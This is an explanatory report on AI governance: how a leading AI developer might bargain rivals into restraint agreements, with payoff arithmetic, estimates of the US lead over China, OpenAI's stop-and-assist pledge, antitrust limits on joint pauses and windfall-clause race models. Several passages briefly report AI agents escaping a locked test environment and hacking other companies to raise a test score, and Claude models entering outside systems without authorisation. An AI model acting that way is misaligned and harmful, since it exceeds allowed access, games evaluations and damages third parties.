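# Using a lead in AI to bring rival developers into agreements on restraint

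## What does a lead in AI give its holder to bargain with?

A handful of companies, most of them American or Chinese, build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The company or country with the most capable systems is the leader, and those developing advanced AI behind it are followers. Analysts usually state the leader's capability lead over a follower as the number of months the follower needs to reach the leader's present level. One proposal for making AI safer is that the leader use this lead to draw followers into a restraint agreement, in which developers accept limits on how fast, or under what conditions, they build more capable AI. The leader could offer money, technology or access to its systems in return. It could also warn that without a deal it will pull further ahead.

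Calls to slow AI development used to come mainly from sceptics, academics and local opponents of data centres. In 2026 they spread to the people who build the systems, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports. In July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies to score higher on a cybersecurity test. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition urging Washington to back an international framework for slowing development.

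In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposed pacing in *We Must Pace the Frontier*: deliberately developing frontier AI, the most capable of its day, more slowly than is possible, without stopping altogether. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favourably (Karpf, 2026, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*). At the end of the month, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Donald Trump covering internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Its terms fall short of a slowdown, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised them as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

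### Who bargains with whom

The simplest bargain is between companies in the same country, such as Anthropic and OpenAI. A company can offer money, research and models, but it has no say over exports or foreign policy, and the law may restrict what it can agree to with a competitor. Amodei wants AI companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, but concedes that some of this coordination is legally difficult and would need government support.

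The United States and China are the two countries that matter most for any worldwide limit on AI development. Governments can grant or withhold things that no company controls, above all permission to export advanced chips. The two governments talk about AI. Trump paid a state visit to China in May 2026, and Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) credits the meeting with putting AI questions on a more pragmatic footing. That autumn, the White House took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. An agreement would need a channel of this sort, although a hotline does not itself limit either country's development.

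A coalition of states might also bargain as a bloc. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) recommends that democracies ease investment in one another's AI infrastructure, do joint safety and security research, and adopt common standards for reporting incidents, so that together they lead AI development. Such a coalition would first have to win over its own members, some of which have leverage of their own. *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race* (Babic and Wong, 2026) points to Saudi Arabia's energy and India's supply of engineers as bargaining capital for countries that build no frontier models.

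These bargains depend on one another. Washington can promise China a slowdown only if it can make OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other American developers slow down, and those companies are competing with each other for the lead that Washington would be trading.

### What restraint might consist of, and why a leader would want company

The mildest restraint is openness, which means that a developer assesses the risks of its models and lets outsiders test and audit them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) would add embedded evaluators, outside inspectors who work in a company with access like an employee's. He would also add speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. His final addition would be pacing itself. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) describes one way to pace, which is to cap the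 compute (chips, data centres and electricity) that companies use for research while they continue to deploy AI.

Barnett and Scher (2025) go much further in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. They want governments to build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to stop AI development on demand, and eventually to use it for a worldwide moratorium that might last decades. They regard a halt as the most credible way to avoid human extinction. Amodei considers a pause both infeasible and undesirable, in part because authoritarian states might then build the technology first, but he thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger if developers used the time well. This disagreement matters for bargaining because an agreement is worth concessions only to the extent that its limits lower the risk.

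A leader that fears a catastrophe could slow down by itself, and Anthropic has taken some steps alone, including embedding evaluators. But a leader that slows down alone loses ground to followers that carry on, and it gets only part of the safety it wanted. The petition's signatories blamed "intense competitive pressure", and American companies and officials fear that China would take the lead if only their side slowed down. Parrack thinks a leader may lose less ground than it seems. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already set OpenAI back by weeks to months, and a steadier pace might have avoided some of that delay.

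A leader also has a self-interested reason to want rivals to join an agreement, since slowing everyone equally keeps the leader in front. Karpf observed that Amodei's company was winning the race, and preparing to sell shares to the public, when Amodei proposed slowing the race. A follower can accept that the proposal is sincere and still see that it favors the leader.

### The bargaining range

A party's outside option is what it expects to get without a deal, and it will reject any deal that gives it less. The bargaining range is the set of deals that both parties prefer to their outside options. If there are no such deals, the parties won't reach an agreement, even with goodwill and skilful diplomacy.

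In an example with invented numbers, a leader and a follower compete for a prize worth 100, which a catastrophe would destroy for both. Racing carries a 30% risk of catastrophe, so the prize survives 70% of the time. The leader wins 70% of races. Racing is worth 0.7 × 0.7 × 100 = 49 to the leader and 0.7 × 0.3 × 100 = 21 to the follower. The remaining 30 is the expected loss from catastrophe.

Now suppose a restraint agreement would cut the risk to 10%, leaving 90 to divide. The follower accepts any share from 21 up, and the leader needs at least 49, so the bargaining range runs from 21 to 41 for the follower. Compared with racing, the agreement raises their combined expected payoff by 20. Splitting that gain evenly gives the leader 59 and the follower 31. The even split is only a convenient assumption, since a patient or stubborn negotiator might do better and a desperate one worse.

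A lead gives its holder a better outside option, and with it a claim to more of the total, but the size of the lead does not affect the gain from an agreement. If the leader won 90% of races, racing would be worth 63 to it and 7 to the follower, and an agreement would still add 20. As long as the two sides agree about the odds, the width of the range depends only on how much risk the agreement removes.

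Whether the leader has to compensate the follower depends on how restraint changes the leader's odds of winning. If both sides slow down and the leader's odds stay at 70%, the leader can expect 63 of the 90 and the follower 27, so both do better than by racing and no compensation is needed. If the limits instead lock in the existing order and raise the leader's odds to 90%, the follower can expect only 9, less than the 21 it expects from racing. The leader must then add a side payment, which is money, technology or access that one party gives another for joining or complying. The payment has to be worth at least 12 to the follower, and the leader can give up to 32 without doing worse than it would by racing. The practical answer to Karpf's point about who benefits from pacing is that the more an agreement protects the leader's position, the more the leader should expect to give in return.

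The same arithmetic shows why a leader would not slow down without an agreement. Suppose that slowing alone cuts the risk only to 25% and lowers the leader's chance of winning to 50%. Each side then expects 37.5, which for the leader is 11.5 less than it would expect from racing. The follower gives up nothing and does better than the 31 it would get from an even split of the gain, so it has little reason to sign an agreement if it expects the leader to slow down anyway.

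### How the range disappears

So far both sides have agreed about the odds. If the follower instead believes that racing and the deal each carry a 10% chance of catastrophe, and expects to draw level and so win half of all races, it values racing at 0.9 × 0.5 × 100 = 45. The leader still wants 49, so together they demand 94 when there is only 90 to divide.

| What the follower believes | Leader needs | Follower needs | Total | Left over from 90 |
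|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the leader | 49 | 21 | 70 | 20 |
| Racing is no riskier than the deal | 49 | 27 | 76 | 14 |
| It will draw level | 49 | 35 | 84 | 6 |
| Both | 49 | 45 | 94 | −4 |

With these numbers, the deal fails only if the follower holds both beliefs. A leader can therefore save it by changing the follower's mind about one of them, with evidence either that racing is dangerous or that the follower will not catch up.

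Both beliefs have some basis in the news of 2026. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), a report in the state newspaper China Daily, put the performance gap between the two countries' best models at around 3%, the lowest on record, and a reader in Beijing could reasonably expect it to close. The two governments may disagree less about the danger of racing. Both had voiced concern about AI's risks by September, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026), but their public statements do not show how probable either government thinks those risks are.

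A follower may also refuse a deal that would leave it better off, because it cares about its rank. Suppose it subtracts half a point for every point by which it trails the leader. On average, racing gives it 21 points and leaves it 28 behind, so racing is worth 21 − 14 = 7 to it. An offer of 25, with 65 for the leader, gives the follower 4 more points than racing but leaves it 40 behind, so the offer is worth only 25 − 20 = 5. The follower will refuse any share below 26. A government that sees AI chiefly as a source of military power may well think this way, since the outcome of a war depends on strength relative to the enemy.

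Babic and Wong argue that this thinking misreads the situation. They compare AI to a stag hunt, a game in which hunters can catch a stag if they all cooperate, or a rabbit each if they hunt alone. No hunter gains by leaving the stag hunt if the others stay. In the prisoner's dilemma, which Axios uses as its comparison, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does. The leader in a stag hunt mostly has to persuade the follower that it will cooperate, while in a prisoner's dilemma it also has to change the payoffs with a reward or a penalty. Babic and Wong base their argument on the fact that one country's use of a model need not stop another from using it. That is true of AI in medicine or software but much less true of military advantage, so the stag hunt looks like a better description of AI commerce than of AI security.

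### Offers and threats

Leverage is the ability to make a deal more attractive to the other side, or to make having no deal less attractive. The leader can offer the follower something it would get only by signing, or threaten to leave it worse off if it refuses.

Offers work best when the leader loses little by making them and the follower gains a lot. If giving the follower access to a model leaves the leader worse off by 2 and the follower better off by 10, including it raises the total gain from agreement from 20 to 28. A leader has many such things to offer because it has already paid to develop them. But some of them would also help the follower to race if the deal failed.

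Threats change how the two sides divide the value of an agreement. Suppose the leader can cut off the follower's supply of chips, which would lower the follower's chance of winning from 30% to 20%. The outside options become 56 for the leader and 14 for the follower, and an even split of the gain now gives them 66 and 24. The leader is 7 better off than before and the follower 7 worse off, but the total value of the agreement is unchanged.

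The threat to pull further ahead has a weakness of its own. Imagine that the leader vows to sprint if the follower refuses, and that sprinting would raise its chance of winning to 80% but also raise the risk of catastrophe to 40%. Carrying out the threat would leave the leader with 0.6 × 0.8 × 100 = 48, which is less than the 49 it gets from racing at the ordinary speed. A follower that does the same sum will suspect a bluff. (Promises raise a similar doubt, the commitment problem: one side will later have reason to break the deal and cannot bind itself now.)

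Some measures can be either offers or threats, depending on the policy already in place. In December 2025 Trump announced that the United States would allow Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, to sell its H200 processors to China for a 25% fee. A government that doesn't yet sell such chips to a rival can offer them in exchange for restraint, but once it sells them it can only threaten to stop. Babic and Wong count foreign dependence on American technology as a source of leverage for the United States. By that reasoning, a complete embargo would leave the United States with no sales it could threaten to end.

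Countries that are behind in AI can make threats too. A country with much weaker models may still be able to attack a data centre, which gives it bargaining power that capability tests would not measure. Barnett and Scher describe a world in which AI advances slowly because countries threaten to sabotage one another's projects. This would require little cooperation, but it would be stable only if each side could see what the other was building and was able to sabotage it, and they rate the risk of war as high. They ask whether credible promises of non-aggression, or a share in the benefits of AI, could turn the standoff into an agreement.

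### How large the US lead was in late 2026

Most estimates put the lead over Chinese models at four to nine months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and placed it about eight months behind the frontier. The research group Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. In October Parrack spoke of a lead of a few months. A month later Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap might grow to as much as nine months.

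Other measures suggest that hardly any lead remained. Stanford University's AI Index, quoted in Business Today (2026), said in April that the gap had "effectively closed", with the best American model ahead by 2.7% in March. Much of the conflict between measures comes from their different units. Epoch AI calculated that, from January 2026, the best open-weight models (those that anyone can download and run) trailed the best closed ones by an average of eight points on its capability index. That is roughly 5% of a leading model's score, and it corresponded to four months of progress. A 3% gap on another test could also represent several months.

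The lead also varied from one skill to another. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of front-end coding, the programming of what users see on a website. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) contrasts this with the lead of six to 12 months that American officials had been counting on. But Kimi K3 trailed in hacking. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that in a simulated attack on a corporate network, run by British and American government testers, the model reached step 17 of 32 on average, against 28.5 for the strongest American models. Comparisons of released models can also miss part of the lead. In April, Anthropic revealed that it had a powerful unreleased model, Claude Mythos. A follower that cannot see what the leader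 is holding back may overrate its own chances, which is one of the two beliefs that shrink the bargaining range.

The American advantage in compute was much larger than the gap in models. Parrack puts it at about nine to one and considers it the real US lead. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) gave an older estimate of 77% of total capacity for the United States and 12% for China, a little over six to one. The ratio between individual companies depends on which ones are compared. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers Minimax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), whereas Parrack estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart. Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the matter, attributes the small gap in models to loopholes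 in American export controls and to distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one.

How much a lead in AI is worth in a negotiation depends on what the follower wants. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, doubts that a marginal advantage in frontier models leads to military domination, and asks why manufacturing, energy and engineering talent should count for so little by comparison. In written testimony for a US congressional hearing in April 2026, Kyle Chan said Chinese policymakers aimed to spread AI through manufacturing, health care and government services, not to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across the full range of abilities). If Chan is right, chips to run AI across the whole economy would tempt Beijing more than a few months' progress at the frontier.

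## Can AI companies agree among themselves to stop, slow down or assist a rival?

In 2018 OpenAI, then a nonprofit research laboratory, made a stop-and-assist pledge in its charter, a statement of principles. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI did, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting" it. The charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI feared that the late stages of AGI development would become a race with no time for safety precautions.

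### The terms of the pledge

The pledge applies only while OpenAI is behind, so as the leader it would have no obligation to its followers. OpenAI also argues in the same charter that it must stay at the cutting edge to have enough influence over AI's effects on society. It therefore meant to compete hard until a rival was about to win. OpenAI suggested that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the rival succeeding within two years, and left the details to "case-by-case agreements". The pledge suits a race with a clear front-runner. When several companies are within months of one another, each can expect to be first, so none has to stop. A follower would also struggle to estimate the leader's chances, because companies keep some of their best models to themselves.

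OpenAI did not say who would judge whether a rival is value-aligned and safety-conscious. That leaves the decision to OpenAI, which has the most to lose from saying yes and could easily find reasons to say no. If the rival were Anthropic, for example, OpenAI could point to its safety record. By Mascellino's account, Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models got into other organisations' systems without authorisation. Anthropic could say something similar about OpenAI. The two chief executives also differ about who should have powerful AI. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, wants to put it "in the hands of as many people as possible", while Amodei called in July for mandatory safety tests and tighter controls on chips and distillation, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). Those positions are not strict opposites, but a reluctant company could cite the difference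 as a reason to refuse.

OpenAI also did not explain what assistance would involve. It might lend researchers, hand over compute or share its safety work. Safety work could make the rival's system safer without speeding up its development, whereas extra compute might well speed it up. The rival would have to want the help, and a company that guards its methods closely may not welcome a competitor's staff.

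### What the pledge does to a race

A company that gets nothing for coming second has a reason to take risks. Suppose two companies have equal chances of winning a prize worth 100, and the chance of a catastrophe that would destroy the prize is 10% if both are careful. One of them could skip some safety tests, raising its own chance of winning to 60% but the risk of catastrophe to 20%. Its expected winnings are 0.9 × 0.5 × 100 = 45 if it is careful and 0.8 × 0.6 × 100 = 48 if it skips the tests, so it skips them.

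Now suppose that second place is worth 30, because the loser joins the winner's project and cares about the result. (In its charter, OpenAI counts its mission as fulfilled if its work helps others build beneficial AGI.) Being careful is then worth 0.9 × (50 + 15) = 58.5 and skipping the tests is worth 0.8 × (60 + 12) = 57.6, so the company keeps the tests. With the other numbers unchanged, it does so whenever second place is worth more than a little over 23.

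The pledge also helps the leading company. If it knows that its closest follower will stop, it can spend the last months testing its system instead of defending its lead. It also has a reason to take safety seriously earlier, since only a safety-conscious project qualifies for help. A third competitor that has made no pledge would remove much of this benefit, because the leader would still have to race and might develop its system faster with the follower's help.

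The weak point in the example is the value of 30 given to second place, because a pledge does not by itself make second place worth anything. Owners who want profits get none from helping a competitor unless the competitor pays, and OpenAI's charter does not provide for payment. The pledge makes most sense for a company that cares more about a good outcome than about who achieves it, and such a company is the least likely to cut corners anyway.

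A company gives up very little by making the pledge. If it puts the chance that the pledge will ever apply at 5%, and the loss from honouring it at 100, its expected loss is 5 on the day it makes the pledge and 100 on the day the pledge falls due. In the meantime the pledge may attract staff who worry about safety. A company that doesn't intend to keep the pledge can make it just as easily, so outsiders learn little from hearing it. The loss from honouring the pledge also grows with the company. Basu reports that in September 2026 OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion. Few investors would pay that price for a company they expected to stand aside when it was close to winning.

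### Whether the pledge still stands

The new principles that Altman published in April 2026 omit the pledge to step aside, as Euronews (2026) noted after comparing them with the charter. Altman lists democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability, and does not mention the charter. He comes closest to the pledge when he writes that he expects OpenAI will sometimes need to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". That describes a joint delay, after which OpenAI carries on. Altman also promises to be transparent about when, how and why the company's principles change, but gives no reason for leaving the pledge out.

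The charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, however, with the pledge intact, and OpenAI could not easily take it down. In October 2025 the company was turning its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation (PBC), a business with a stated public purpose alongside profit. It signed a memorandum of understanding on the terms with the California Attorney General (2025). The memorandum's fourth point commits the PBC to publish the charter, "which describes the principles the PBC will use to execute the Mission". The San Francisco Superior Court has jurisdiction over disputes, and the memorandum ends only if both parties agree in writing.

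So OpenAI has a duty to publish the pledge, but it is more doubtful that it has a duty to keep it. The attorney general could argue that the state dropped its objections to the restructuring partly because OpenAI presented the charter as the principles it "will use", and that OpenAI would have misled the state if it openly disowned one of them. OpenAI could answer that it agreed only to publish, and that the charter leaves both the trigger and the assistance to later agreements. OpenAI's argument seems stronger. It must give the California Attorney General 21 days' notice before approving certain changes, including changes to the corporation's mission but not to the OpenAI Charter. A rival hoping for assistance is not a party to the memorandum.

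Another provision would make the pledge easier for OpenAI to keep if it wanted to. On safety and security questions, the corporation's board must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. If directors thought it was unsafe to race a rival that was close to AGI, they could stop without having to show that stopping was good for investors. The pledge therefore remains a public statement that OpenAI is free to honour but nobody could readily enforce.

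### When the leader makes the offer

Under a stop-and-assist pledge, the follower stops competing and gets nothing in return. A leader could try to get the same result by offering followers something in exchange, such as a merger, a place in a joint project, or use of its best model if they stop training their own.

In the earlier example, the race is worth 49 to the leader and 21 to the follower, and they have 90 to divide if an agreement reduces the risk of catastrophe. If a merger reduces the risk by as much, the follower's owners will want at least 21 of the 90, or about 23% of the merged company. The leader can give them up to 41, or nearly 46%, without doing worse than it would in the race. A merger has an advantage over most promises because the shares change hands at once, so the follower doesn't have to rely on a payment that may come years later. It also ends the race between the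 two companies.

In a joint project, the companies would pool their frontier research and go on selling separate products. Whether the project lasts depends largely on who has the chips, because a follower that has kept its data centres can leave when the terms no longer suit it, while one that has moved its compute into the project can't easily restart its own programme. Giving a follower access to the leader's model would require less of both sides. The follower would keep its customers and save the cost of training, but it would come to depend on a competitor. A sensible follower would insist on a long contract, since the leader could otherwise raise the price or end the access after the follower's own researchers have gone.

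None of these arrangements can stop employees from leaving. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and staff unhappy with a merger could also start another company, although they would now need far more money for compute. A merger between two companies also does not restrain other developers.

Some people would regard a merger of the strongest developers as a danger in itself. OpenAI promised in its charter to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power", and Altman would rather see control of superintelligence spread among people than held by a few companies. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta made a similar case in July, Axios reports, presenting widely available AI as a safeguard against control by a handful of companies and governments. A follower that believes this will ask for more in return for merging, or refuse outright. Competition authorities can also challenge a merger that may substantially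 lessen competition, and OpenAI's nonprofit parent would have to notify California before consenting to a change of control.

### From petition to accord

In 2026 the companies' leaders and staff asked for rules that would apply to everyone, but the companies did not offer one another mergers. By mid-July Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had each called in writing for regulation of frontier AI, a convergence that Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes as the first of its kind.

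The employees' petition, "Pacing the Frontier", followed on 28 July. It asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever became necessary, but did not call for a slowdown yet, according to Fortune (2026). The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. An early list had 1,134 names or anonymous entries, with 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Support was wide, though heavily weighted towards Anthropic, and employees who sign a petition do not commit their employers. That same week, Jensen Huang of Nvidia had rallied Meta, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI behind a letter in favour of open-weight models, which are hard to fit into any slowdown because a developer cannot recall a model that others have downloaded.

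In September Amodei turned the idea into a plan. He had seen little sense in a slowdown in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the risks of stronger ones. He changed his mind because AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly by helping to build its successors, and because in July OpenAI's agents had broken into other companies' systems. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

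Each of the plan's three steps needs the consent of more parties than the one before. The first is for a company to admit embedded evaluators, which it can do by itself and which Anthropic has committed to do. The second is an agreement among companies in democratic countries. In the third, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei does not insist on this order, and he expects some steps to be much harder than others.

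Amodei argues that if developers coordinated their pace, they would have time for safety work without losing commercial advantage. A company that expected to overtake Anthropic within the year might well disagree.

Altman and Musk responded favourably, but their companies signed a much weaker agreement later that month. Six companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI.) Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* also calls it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Under its terms, as Mascellino reports them, each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, watch for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and make sure that its models do not hack into systems.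 An internal team and then an outside auditor should check that these controls work, with an independent committee of the board overseeing both. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices.

The accord does not limit how quickly a company may develop AI or how much compute it may use. It consists of six parallel promises, and no company's commitment depends on what the others do. It has no enforcement mechanism, though Trump called it "morally binding". According to Basu, Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start", whereas David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated the matter as largely settled. The accord depends on executives acting on internal safety warnings, but on the day it was signed, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed such warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

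The signatories added dates in December. They agreed to form their monitoring teams, hire auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to hold a board committee meeting by then. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Still, the accord provides for outside auditors and a regular meeting of the companies, which a later restraint agreement would need.

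### What antitrust law allows

If those meetings moved from auditing to limits on development, the companies would need legal advice. Anthropic's research institute has stated that the company would expect to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) argues that US law might forbid such an agreement.

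Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds as illegal per se, regardless of the justification. Agreements to limit output are a standard example, because the Supreme Court considers them very likely to harm competition. A joint pause is, in form, an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

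The companies' risk depends on the agreement's design. Felstead examines a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which developers test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses work on it and the others pause work on similar models. They investigate the danger, reduce it, and resume work once the models meet specified safety thresholds.

If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and little legal risk, but also little reason to expect a pause. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, asked all laboratories to stop large training runs for six months, and none did. A formal agreement would bind the companies more tightly, but is the option a court is most likely to condemn. As a compromise, each company could sign its own contract with a shared auditor, which would run the tests and trigger the pauses.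 Felstead finds this easier to defend, although one company's failed test would still hold back another company's products. The accord's signatories have so far agreed only to hire auditors, but they could move towards such an arrangement by choosing the same auditor and letting it call a pause.

The verification, notification and penalties for cheating that would make a pause credible to the participants would also prove to a court that they had an agreement. Payments would probably increase the legal risk, because a plaintiff could argue that a leader who compensated a follower for stopping was paying it to withdraw from competition. By the same reasoning, OpenAI could safely make its stop-and-assist pledge alone, but the "case-by-case agreement" that put it into effect would be a contract in which one competitor promised another to stop competing.

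Companies could argue that they paused for safety, but the Supreme Court has rejected a similar defence. A society of engineers had defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work, and the Court rejected this as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead accepts that AI may be different, since a catastrophe would mostly harm people who had no part in any transaction, and that a court might be more lenient towards monitored pauses that follow failed tests. But a company's lawyers have to plan for years of litigation, triple damages, class actions and suits by state attorneys general, who can sue even if federal officials choose not to. Support from the White House would not remove these risks, and the accord creates no legal duty that a company could cite as its reason for pausing.

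Legal suspicion of a pause is reasonable, because a cartel might also want one to protect its members' positions and delay costly new products. Felstead opposes a general exemption for AI companies and wants a narrow one, with conditions that stop them from using safety as a cover for collusion.

The quicker remedy would be guidance from the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission on which kinds of pause they would judge by the rule of reason. The two agencies have opened a joint inquiry into how they should treat collaboration between competitors, and several submissions ask them to protect joint work on AI safety. Guidance would reassure companies about federal prosecution, but private plaintiffs and states could still sue them.

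A federal statute requiring frontier developers to stop when their models crossed specified capability thresholds would do more, because companies that stopped would be obeying the law rather than conspiring. The accord leaves room for later legislation, but a law that only copied its four layers of control would not help, since none of them requires anyone to stop. Felstead calls a statute the cleanest solution and the least likely in the near term. Duball reports that Trump continues to oppose federal legislation, and House Speaker Mike Johnson has described consensus on the subject as "elusive".

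## Can a promise to share future profits buy restraint today?

A company runs less legal risk by promising to give money away than by joining a pause, since a donation takes no product off the market. Under a windfall clause, an AI company binds itself to give away a share of its profits if they become extraordinarily large. O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020), who received some of their funding from OpenAI, worked out the idea in detail in *The Windfall Clause*. They mainly wanted to spread AI's wealth and cushion people who lose their jobs to it. Other researchers later asked whether such a promise could make an AI race safer.

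### How the Windfall Clause works

The amount a company owes depends on its annual profits as a share of gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world produces in a year. O'Keefe and colleagues illustrate the clause with a schedule that, like an income tax, applies each rate only to the profits inside its bracket.

| Profits as a share of GWP | Share of the profits in that bracket given away |
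|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

A company that earned $5 trillion in profits in 2060, when the world economy is worth $268 trillion, would owe nothing on the first $268 billion, 1% of the next $2,412 billion ($24.12 billion) and 20% of the remaining $2,320 billion ($464 billion). The total would be $488.12 billion, a little under 10% of its profits. A company that earned 5% of gross world product would owe about 16%.

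These thresholds are very high. Apple, the most profitable technology company of 2018, earned about 0.06% of GWP that year and would have owed nothing. Saudi Aramco was the only existing firm that would have owed anything. O'Keefe and colleagues found no company in history that would have reached the 20% rate. They included the 1% rate so that signatories would get used to paying while the sums were small, and would find it harder to argue later that they had never meant to be bound.

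The company signs its contract with a distributor, an organisation that receives the money and spends it for the general good. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open who the distributor should be and sketch several designs, including a trust that would pay individuals directly. Rival AI companies are not among the intended recipients, which matters a good deal for how the contract affects a race.

In return, the company can hope for public goodwill, easier recruitment and a lower risk that governments will seize its assets. It also pays very little at the start. Suppose it has a 1% chance of earning that $5 trillion by 2060 and would then owe $488.12 billion every year forever. Discounted at 10% a year, the promise has an expected cost of $649 million today, about 60% more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015.

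### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) provides a simple model of an AI race that can help show what such a promise might do. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and then chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

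A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins and the rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its "enmity" towards the rival. If *e* is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the closest follower by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake it only by cutting its own safety below *s* − Δ. Overtaking is worth at most *s* − Δ to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. The follower holds back as long as *s* is no greater than Δ/*e*, so the leader chooses that level, or complete safety if its lead is at least as large as *e*. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.6, the leader's safety is 0.5,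 and half of all races end in disaster. A longer lead or lower enmity would make the leader more careful.

Teams choose a different *s* when they know less about capabilities. If no team knows any capability, even its own, each chooses *s* = μ/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1. If each knows only its own capability *x*, it chooses *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again up to 1. With two teams, and with μ and *e* both equal to 1, the chance of disaster is 50% if no team knows any capability, and 67% if each knows only its own or all know everyone's. With five teams, the chance rises to 80% in the first case and 83% in the other two.

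Armstrong and colleagues conclude that extra teams usually increase the danger, and that teams are safest when they know nothing about their positions in the race. The second finding complicates the idea that a leader can save a deal by proving that the follower will not catch up. In the model, such proof makes the race safer if it shows a wide gap, but leads both sides to cut corners if the gap is narrow.

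### Adding a pledge to the race

Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, extended this model. Every team promises that, if it wins, it will donate a share τ of the prize to good causes. Teams value donated money less than money they keep, and a number *d*, the "donation enmity", measures how much less. At 0 a donated dollar is as good as a kept one, and at 1 it is worthless to the team. If the winner's AI works, the payoffs are now:

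- for the winner, 1 − τ*d*;
- for a loser, (1 − τ)(1 − *e*) + τ(1 − *d*).

A company that would hate to see its rival grow rich may not mind the rival's money paying for hospitals. The pledge therefore narrows the gap between winning and losing, and the teams race as if their enmity had fallen from *e* to *e*(1 − τ)/(1 − τ*d*). This raises the leader's safety from Δ/*e* to Δ/*e* × (1 − τ*d*)/(1 − τ), again up to a maximum of 1.

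In the example with a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.6, suppose *d* is 0.2, so both companies value a donated dollar at 80 cents.

| Share of the prize pledged | Leader's safety | Leader's expected payoff | Follower's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 10% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.24 |
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.54 |
| 56% | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.62 |

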